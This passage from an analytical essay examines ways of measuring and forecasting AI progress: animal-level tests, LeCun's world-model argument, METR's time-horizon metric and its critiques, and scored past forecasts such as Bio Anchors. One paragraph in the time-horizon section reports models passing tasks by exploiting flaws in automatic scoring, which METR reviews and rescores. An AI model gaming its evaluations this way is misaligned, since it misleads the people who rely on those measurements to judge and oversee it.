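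These experiments are good evidence that an AI system could lack an ability that children have and that many animals show in the laboratory. They don't show that any system is at the level of a rat or a parrot, because no rat or parrot has played the game. A parrot that can find a nut under a cup using its own eyes and beak might do badly at steering the game's cartoon hedgehog.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun, proposed a more demanding test, the "embodied Turing test". Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to pass for a person in written conversation, whereas theirs requires an artificial animal to deal with the physical world about as skilfully as the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. Zador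 and colleagues wanted researchers to focus less on language and games, which are mostly human specialities, and more on abilities that animals have been evolving for over 500 million years.

The proposal doesn't require ranking species such as the beaver and the squirrel, since each has its own test. Its weakness is that the tests measure mind and body together. A robot squirrel might miss the branch because it misjudged the distance or because its motors were too weak. Testing a simulated squirrel with a realistic simulated body would help to separate these causes.

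A fair comparison with an animal would start by giving both sides the same information and the same choice of actions. *Exploring Exploration* (2020) describes how researchers did this with children, who explored a virtual maze using a home-made controller that offered exactly the four actions available to the AI agents. Some animals could take part in the same way. Researchers have collected data from primates in a virtual world, and the designers of the Animal-AI game kept its controls simple partly so that primates could use them.

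The researchers would also have to report how much practice the animal and the program each had. A bee that learns a task from 80 rewards hasn't shown the same ability as a program that learns it from millions of attempts, even if their scores match. The researchers would need to rule out shortcuts, as Zhang and colleagues did by moving the rewarded picture around and checking that the bees weren't following the smell of sugar. They would also need to find out whether the animal was trying, perhaps by mixing in easy trials that it almost never fails when it is hungry.

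Moravec's experience with commercial robots suggests that the test should also be long. Customers wanted six months of work without a serious mistake, and they rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A robot rat should have to spend months in a building where people move the furniture, block its usual routes and hide its charger.

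### LeCun's case for starting with animals

In February 2023, LeCun posted that researchers would have to reach "Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI" before human-level AI and were nowhere near it. Language models have since begun to do research mathematics, but his view has hardly changed. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that AI systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He told the BBC that no robot was "nearly as good at understanding the physical world as a rat". In July he said at a Paris conference that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026).

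He has a commercial interest in this view. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised more than a billion dollars to build an alternative to language models. But he held the view long before he founded the company, and he has given detailed reasons for it.

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun calls his goal "advanced machine intelligence", meaning the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field. What they lack, he thinks, is a world model, which predicts what will happen next if they take a particular action:

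next state = f(current state, action).

A machine with a good world model can plan, even in situations that are new to it. It tries different sequences of actions in the model, compares the predicted results with its goal, and carries out the best sequence.

LeCun thinks language models are badly suited to learning such a model because they predict by giving a probability to every token that could come next. This is feasible for text because the vocabulary contains only around 100,000 tokens, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels, about as coarse as those the bees saw, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or more than 10¹²⁰. A system that has to predict every pixel anyway will produce a blurred average of the possibilities.

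His alternative, called JEPA, uses one network to turn each frame into a short summary and another to predict the next summary from the current one. Developers train the two together to make

‖ predicted summary − actual summary ‖²

as small as possible. The summaries can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as where each drop lands when a bottle breaks. Training can fail if the first network gives every frame the same summary, because the prediction is then always perfect and completely useless. Much of the difficulty lies in preventing this.

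The approach has had some success with robots. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. *AMI not AGI?*, a later post on the blog that published Liberman's, reports that the system could then plan how to pick up and put down objects in two laboratories where it hadn't been trained. This shows that a machine can learn useful things about objects mostly by watching. A rat does much more than move objects, so V-JEPA 2 isn't close to LeCun's own standard.

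LeCun uses the example of a pen standing on its tip to explain the problem. A toddler knows that the pen will fall and doesn't try to guess in which direction. He told the BBC that a language model might commit to one direction. This is a weak claim about what models write, since a model can write that the direction is unpredictable. The example works better for a robot that has to catch the pen, because an answer in words wouldn't help it do that.

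He also argues from the amount of data, most recently in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT Home reported on 30 November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

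child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes.

A small child has already seen as much data as the largest models are trained on, although a person would need about 400,000 years to read all that training text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

The calculation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The two totals are nearly equal, so the amount of data can't explain why the child understands falling objects and the model doesn't. The argument has to be that video contains something that text lacks. But children who are born blind learn about the physical world without any of this visual data. A rat has poor eyesight and lives for two or three years, so it sees far less than a four-year-old child, yet it is LeCun's example of an animal that understands the world better than any robot. Touch and movement must supply some of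 that understanding, and evolution some of the rest, since a foal can stand within hours of birth, before it has seen much.

Other researchers agree with LeCun about the problem but are less confident about the solution. Ingmar Posner, who runs an AI laboratory at Oxford, is also building world models and told the BBC that nobody can say how long it will take. He added that in 2017 most people would have guessed that something like ChatGPT was decades away. LeCun is cautious too, and said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path towards human intelligence.

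### Students before rats

AI passed the bar exam before any robot could match a rat. This is an extreme case of Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec noticed that computers matched adults at draughts long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old.

Moravec argues that early computers seemed brilliant because people do arithmetic extremely badly, and that we misjudge how much work our brains are doing. We calculate slowly, at about one digit a second, because we use tens of billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving. He imagined an engineer rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits that each did 100 calculations a second. That brain would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as a 1 MIPS computer.

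The paradox is a tendency with many exceptions. Predicting the weather a month ahead is hard for both people and computers, and telling whether a room is light or dark is easy for both, but nobody collects these cases because they aren't surprising. We therefore can't predict how hard a task will be for AI by simply reversing how hard it is for people.

Still, the paradox is a serious problem for a ladder with animals at the bottom. If the rat is a rung below the student, AI should have reached it first. Language models can reason and make plans that no rat could, but if that counts as passing the rat, "rat-level" no longer has anything to do with what rats are good at, and almost any program that handles language would qualify. Aschenbrenner's version partly avoids the difficulty by starting with a preschooler, but preschoolers can also run, climb and find objects.

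LeCun's claim that animal-level AI must come first could mean that human-level AI has to do everything a person can do, including housework, and so needs a good grasp of the physical world. That is true by definition, but it doesn't limit what AI might do in mathematics or programming in the meantime. He might instead mean that high-level reasoning can't develop without that grasp. The mathematics results count heavily against this, since GPT-6 Astra solved research-level problems while robots were still struggling with dishwashers.

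LeCun replies that mathematics and programming are well-defined, predictable problems, and that language models mostly accumulate knowledge and "regurgitate" it. The point about well-defined problems is reasonable, because a proof can be checked in a way that work in a messy kitchen can't. "Regurgitate" is much harder to defend when a model solves a problem that no AI had solved before. LeCun also says that human intelligence is highly specialised and shouldn't be called general. If he is right, there is little reason to expect machines to acquire abilities in the order that they evolved in animals.

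Moravec made a similar mistake about the order. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, when engineers combined reasoning programs with a monkey-like robot's simulation of the world. He thought that without that simulation, a program's symbols would mean nothing until a person interpreted them. His example of the monkey-like stage was a robot that, when asked about the candles on the table, explains that it put them there to please its owner, who enjoys eating by candlelight. Chatbots could hold that conversation years ago, but getting a robot to set the table reliably in an unfamiliar house is still a research problem.

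Driving is harder to place. LeCun points out that there are no "Level 5" cars, which could drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could, but driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. They handle traffic better than a rat could, though they couldn't find their way through a hedge as a rat can. They are above the animal in one physical environment and far below it in most others, so even among physical skills there isn't a single animal level for a machine to reach.

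People who forecast AI progress therefore have little reason to treat animal levels as early warnings. Anyone who waited for a robot as capable as a cat before worrying about expert-level AI would have missed the rise of systems that write software and break into computer networks. Animal levels are more relevant to predicting when machines will take over physical work. Cleaners and plumbers need many of a rat's abilities, including balance, a sense of place and the ability to recover when something slips, and a high exam score is not evidence that a machine has any of them.

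## Task length in human hours as a replacement for the rungs

Rats and students are poor units for measuring AI, but we can still measure it against people by asking how long they need to do a task. METR, the organisation that tested GPT-4 with and without extra tools, has published such a measure, called the time horizon, since March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the two hours measure the task's difficulty rather than the model's running time.

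The time horizon improves the ladder's claim about spacing more than its other three claims. Nobody can say how far a PhD is above a high schooler, but a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. The time horizon doesn't establish whether AI ability is one quantity, because a model could have a long horizon in programming and a short one in everything else.

### Timing people, then testing models

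*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading tool to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

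The tasks came from three collections of very different difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human working time puts the three on a common scale. Overlapping scores serve the same purpose in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To get the times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

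Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where σ is the logistic curve again, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope.

### An example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve of its success rate against task length.

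It is easiest to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Going from 27 minutes to 289 minutes multiplies the length by 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. So the slope is

1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41 log-odds per doubling of length.

An eight-hour task is 480 / 289 = 1.66 times as long as the horizon, or 0.73 doublings longer. The log-odds of success are then −0.73 × 0.41 = −0.30, and the predicted chance is

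1 / (1 + e^0.30) = about 43%.

The same curve predicts that this model will complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 22% of forty-hour tasks, which would take a person a week of work. The model should therefore fail some tasks shorter than its time horizon and finish some longer ones, though the forty-hour figure assumes that the curve holds at lengths METR had not tested.

### From four minutes to a working week

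In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The values in the table up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
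| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | 16 hours or more |

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's April article, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

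The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its pace is usually given as a doubling time, which depends on the starting year chosen for the trend. In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. On the older set of tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days, so changing the tasks alone made progress look about a fifth faster. Most recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months.

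Progress on this scale has been rapid but not steady, since the doubling time depends on the starting year.

These differences matter a great deal to a forecaster. Suppose a model has a horizon of exactly 16 hours and we want to know when one will reach 167 hours, the amount that Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. The second figure is 10.4 times the first, which is

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.38 doublings.

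| Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 days |
| About 4 months | about 410 days |
| 196 days | about 660 days |

Counting from March 2026, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month by January 2027 at the fastest rate and by January 2028 at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues had expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that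 take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are therefore third-hand. If they are right, models would go from forty-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month after just over two more doublings, or between seven and eight months.

METR also reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The comparison used Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, and METR cautioned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

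### What a doubling is worth

On METR's chart, a doubling from one minute to two looks the same as a doubling from eight hours to sixteen. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by dropping the assumption and using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with length.

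Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises in nearly a straight line with task length, as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In the table, the horizon doubled 4.1 times in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or once every 174 days. It doubled 2.4 times in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, or once every 113 days. Most of the earlier rise was in the flat stretch, where a model needs little extra ability to lengthen its horizon, and all of the later rise was above it. If Fithian is right, growth in ability sped up by more than the doubling times suggest. We can't determine the rate from three models with wide margins of error, but the flat stretch doesn't explain the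 speed-up after early 2025.

Measuring tasks in human hours improves the spacing between levels but doesn't fully fix it. Hours are real units, unlike school years assigned by an executive, and researchers can check whether equal steps in hours are equally hard for AI. Fithian found that some equal steps were not equally hard.

### Few long tasks and few timed people

The top of the scale rests on little data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

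Lee reports that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, who works at METR and led the team behind GPQA.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long and the growth rate stays the same. But the growth rate becomes unreliable too when new models solve nearly every task, because they then fail too few to show where their limit is.

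In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to METR's human testers as well as its tasks. He calls the sample of testers "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's own peers. Most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the two harder collections of tasks in the original study, and METR left out the failures when it calculated task lengths. If slower workers were more likely to give up, the recorded lengths are too short.

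METR thinks its human task times are more likely to be too long than too short, because the testers were new to each project. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares the testers to new hires or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues used tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

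A 16-hour horizon could then mean anything from 53 minutes to 3 hours 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. This is a milder form of the old problem of choosing a human baseline. Dividing every task length by the same number doesn't change the doubling time and only delays the date at which AI reaches a given length. If the horizon doubles every four months, the delay is about nine months for a factor of 5 and about seventeen months for a factor of 18.

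### Half the time is a low bar

Gary Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 that people were panicking over a measure that requires a model to succeed only half the time. He pointed out that reliability has been the main problem with these systems, and that even if Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%.

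He is right about the 50% success level. In the original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter. Almost nobody would hand over a five-hour task with a 50% chance of success unless they could check the result quickly and try again easily.

METR replies that the trend is much the same at 50% and 80% success rates. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but says it can't measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks, most of them extremely short. For example, a 99% chance of success has log-odds of 4.6, which on the curve for Opus 4.5 is 11.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or a task of about seven seconds. A single faulty task could change the result at that length, so the seven-second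 figure isn't reliable.

The 50% success rate also combines two kinds of unreliability. METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Users can learn to avoid tasks that a model always fails, but the inconsistent ones are more troublesome because one success doesn't guarantee another. Task length is also only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5 could do many tasks that were longer than some it always failed.

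Cheating can also change the measured horizon a lot, depending on how METR counts it. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring instead of doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them. Suppose that in every ten runs near its horizon, a model succeeds without cheating in five, cheats in two and fails in three. Its success rate is 50% if METR counts cheating as failure, 62.5% if it discards those runs, and 70% if it accepts them. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, a shift from 50% to 70% would more than quadruple the horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR gave three values depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider them robust.

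### Whether it carries over to other work

A year earlier, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had raised a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised the care that went into METR's tasks but thought the tasks' difficulty shouldn't be rated by how long people take. Counting the letter r in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, but models with horizons of many minutes got it wrong.

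Within METR's own collection of tasks, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because differences in human time account for about 83% of the variation in models' average success from task to task. But the tasks are all of one broad kind, so a horizon measured on them may not hold for other kinds.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The same model might then manage programming tasks that take people hours, but only tasks that take them seconds or minutes in another field. This is the same jagged profile, measured in time. The phrase "a 16-hour model" refers to 16 hours of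 software work.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they involve no dealings with other people, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

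In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's own researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgment and are hard to check automatically, like the work that Dario Amodei was least sure models would master.

Another of METR's measures compares costs instead of using pass marks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained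 about 1.5%, which people would have achieved for under $4,000. On small budgets it achieved more per dollar than people did, but its progress then levelled off while people kept finding improvements.

The most serious challenge comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often their models succeed at tasks inside the companies. He estimated that the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

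Some of that gap comes from the difference between a contractor and someone who knows the project. Adjusting for that difference, a factor of 5 to 18, would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to between two- and sevenfold. Messier tasks could explain much of the rest. He also compares success on real work with a projection from a general index, because METR had not run these models on the companies' tasks.

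Forecasters most need to know whether the gap is growing. If real work always lags tidy tasks by a factor of 33, it is five doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach each length on real work about twenty months after it does on METR's chart. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every year, and METR's doubling time won't apply to real research. Four months is only long enough for about one doubling, so these records can't yet show whether the slowdown will last.

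## How past extrapolations have been scored

Forecasters have been extending AI trends for long enough that many of their predicted dates have passed. Researchers usually check these extrapolations in one of three ways. They hide the newest data, fit a trend to the rest and see how well it predicts what they hid. They compare a dated forecast with the result once it comes due. Or they grade the claims in a few-years-old essay one by one.

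Hiding some of the data and predicting it gives an immediate result and shows the size of a typical error, but the researchers already know how things turned out when they choose what to predict. Nobody can adjust a dated forecast afterwards, but it may be years before it can be scored. Grading an essay covers the claims people argue about, but the grader has to decide what those claims meant.

Deadlines matter when the question is about pace. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own 69 dated forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss a year later, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. The report defends this strictness on the grounds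 that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

### Predicting data that researchers held back

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a test of several ways to extend benchmark trends. The researchers divided the models into four equal groups. They fitted each method to one group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it. They counted errors only for the leading models.

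The best method used a straight line to get from a model's release date to a general ability score, the first principal component of its benchmark results. An S-shaped curve then turned that ability into a score on a particular benchmark. The error was 0.082, or about eight percentage points, measured as

RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²).

The root mean square error (RMSE) gives large misses extra weight. Three forecasts that miss by 2, 5 and 13 points have an RMSE of about eight. A forecaster with that record could tell whether a benchmark score would reach 30% or 60%, but not which of two rival models would score higher. The figure is also rough, because there were few leading models to test it on.

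Release date predicted scores better than raw training computation did. This does not necessarily undermine Aschenbrenner's argument from growing computation to growing ability, because release dates also reflect improvements in algorithms and training methods. However, a forecast based only on dates would not change if companies stopped building data centres.

A trend can also pass this kind of test because somebody picked it for being straight. Suppose a forecaster looks through 20 unrelated measures, each with a one in ten chance of rising in a straight line by luck. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the forecaster chooses that measure, hides its last year and then "predicts" it, the prediction will work well, since the last year was part of the reason for choosing the measure. Success over a year also may not carry over to the longer periods people care about,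 a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises for tests of AI forecasters.

### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had created the MATH benchmark, offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

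| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given a probability for every possible score, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far into the range they thought very unlikely. They had expected MATH to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. He also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50%.

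Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If it had waited a day, the official record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Scoring a forecast at a single deadline can therefore be badly misleading. The next year's result made it clear that the forecasts were too low. The 2021 forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023, according to AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023), and the result was about 70%.

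The forecasters might have done better by looking at other new benchmarks. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A low score on a new test may only mean that few people have worked on it yet.

Forecasters did better once they had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did. He ranked AI experts from a separate tournament above its "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, whose forecasts of AI progress had been too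 cautious.

Scoring even these results required detailed rules. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH. One of the people behind the questions said this score didn't count, because the human contestants had worked without calculators and a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possibilities.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

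At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be by the end of the year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
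| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The RMSE for the four percentages is about 12 points. That is larger than the eight-point error on hidden data, although the benchmarks were different and these forecasters really didn't know the answers. It is much smaller than the 38-point miss on MATH.

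Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench Verified scores had stopped short of the forecast, since it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied that at least 16% were, so flaws in the benchmark, rather than in the forecast, may explain part of the shortfall.

Most of these forecasters expected very fast progress, and half of them thought that machines would be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. Predicting scores well therefore doesn't show that someone knows when AI will reach a human level.

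The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a more cautious panel in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

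The apparent five-year error rests on a difference of three problems. One reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so 14% means about two solved and 33% means five. With so few problems, the 33% has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts were probably too pessimistic, as the institute's earlier study of MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark also found, but this result alone is weak evidence of that.

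### Bio Anchors

Hans Moravec compared computers with brains to predict when his robots would arrive. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a much more elaborate comparison to forecast human-level AI in Bio Anchors, the report that the bee comparison was meant to check. She asked how much computation training such a system would take and when somebody could afford it.

Nobody knew the amount, so she took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to those she found more plausible. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how long a task the system had to learn to plan. Another added up the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. The waiting time is then roughly

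years = log₁₀(computation needed / computation available) / OOMs gained per year.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. If human-level AI needs 10³⁵, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, and close the gap in about 21 years. Her full model was more complicated, and its median date was 2053.

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with being close on how fast spending would grow and the price of computation would fall. But effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, which would close the same gap in under 12 years. These growth rates come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the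 model against Epoch AI's data. With these rates, that version gives a date of 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Compounded over six years, the difference is (3 / 1.3)⁶, or about 150-fold, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. Much of the rest came from not accounting for companies training their models for longer.

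Her main source, a study of ImageNet, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as human-level AI. This was sensible, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She had also warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

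Alexander says the date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. But human-level AI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, not with an outcome. Events have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her estimate of how much computation would be enough for human-level AI, and the 2030 forecast depends on that estimate as much as the 2053 forecast did.

When the report came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such guesses have no real connection to what a machine needs, and that researchers would find new methods long before the 2050s. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but that no new method has changed the field enough to count. A critic of the review disagreed, arguing that letting models reason for longer was the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, because GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4,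 while earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Another reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much it can change the long-run trend.

They also disagree about the averaging. Alexander points out that the extreme guesses cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. The critic answers that if a method produces an estimate based on worms, we have less reason to trust its other estimates, even if the average looks reasonable. I think this is a good objection to Cotra's estimate of the computation needed. It has much less force against the growth rates, which anyone can measure.

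### Three gradings of Aschenbrenner's essay

Aschenbrenner's essay is easier to grade than most because he gave numbers and dates for the growth of computation, spending and revenue. In June 2025, a year after it came out, one reviewer compared it with public data and found most of the inputs on pace. Four big technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion that year, more than the $300 billion the essay's trend implied for the whole world. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of the expected 300,000, and revenue was several months behind schedule.

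The reviewer had weaker evidence for the trend in algorithms. Published improvements since GPT-4 seemed to add up to a 3.5-fold to tenfold gain, which the reviewer spread over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. That would fit Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier, and over that period the same gains are only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. Companies' secret methods could make up the difference, but a reader pointed out that many published savings turn out to be worthless in large training runs.

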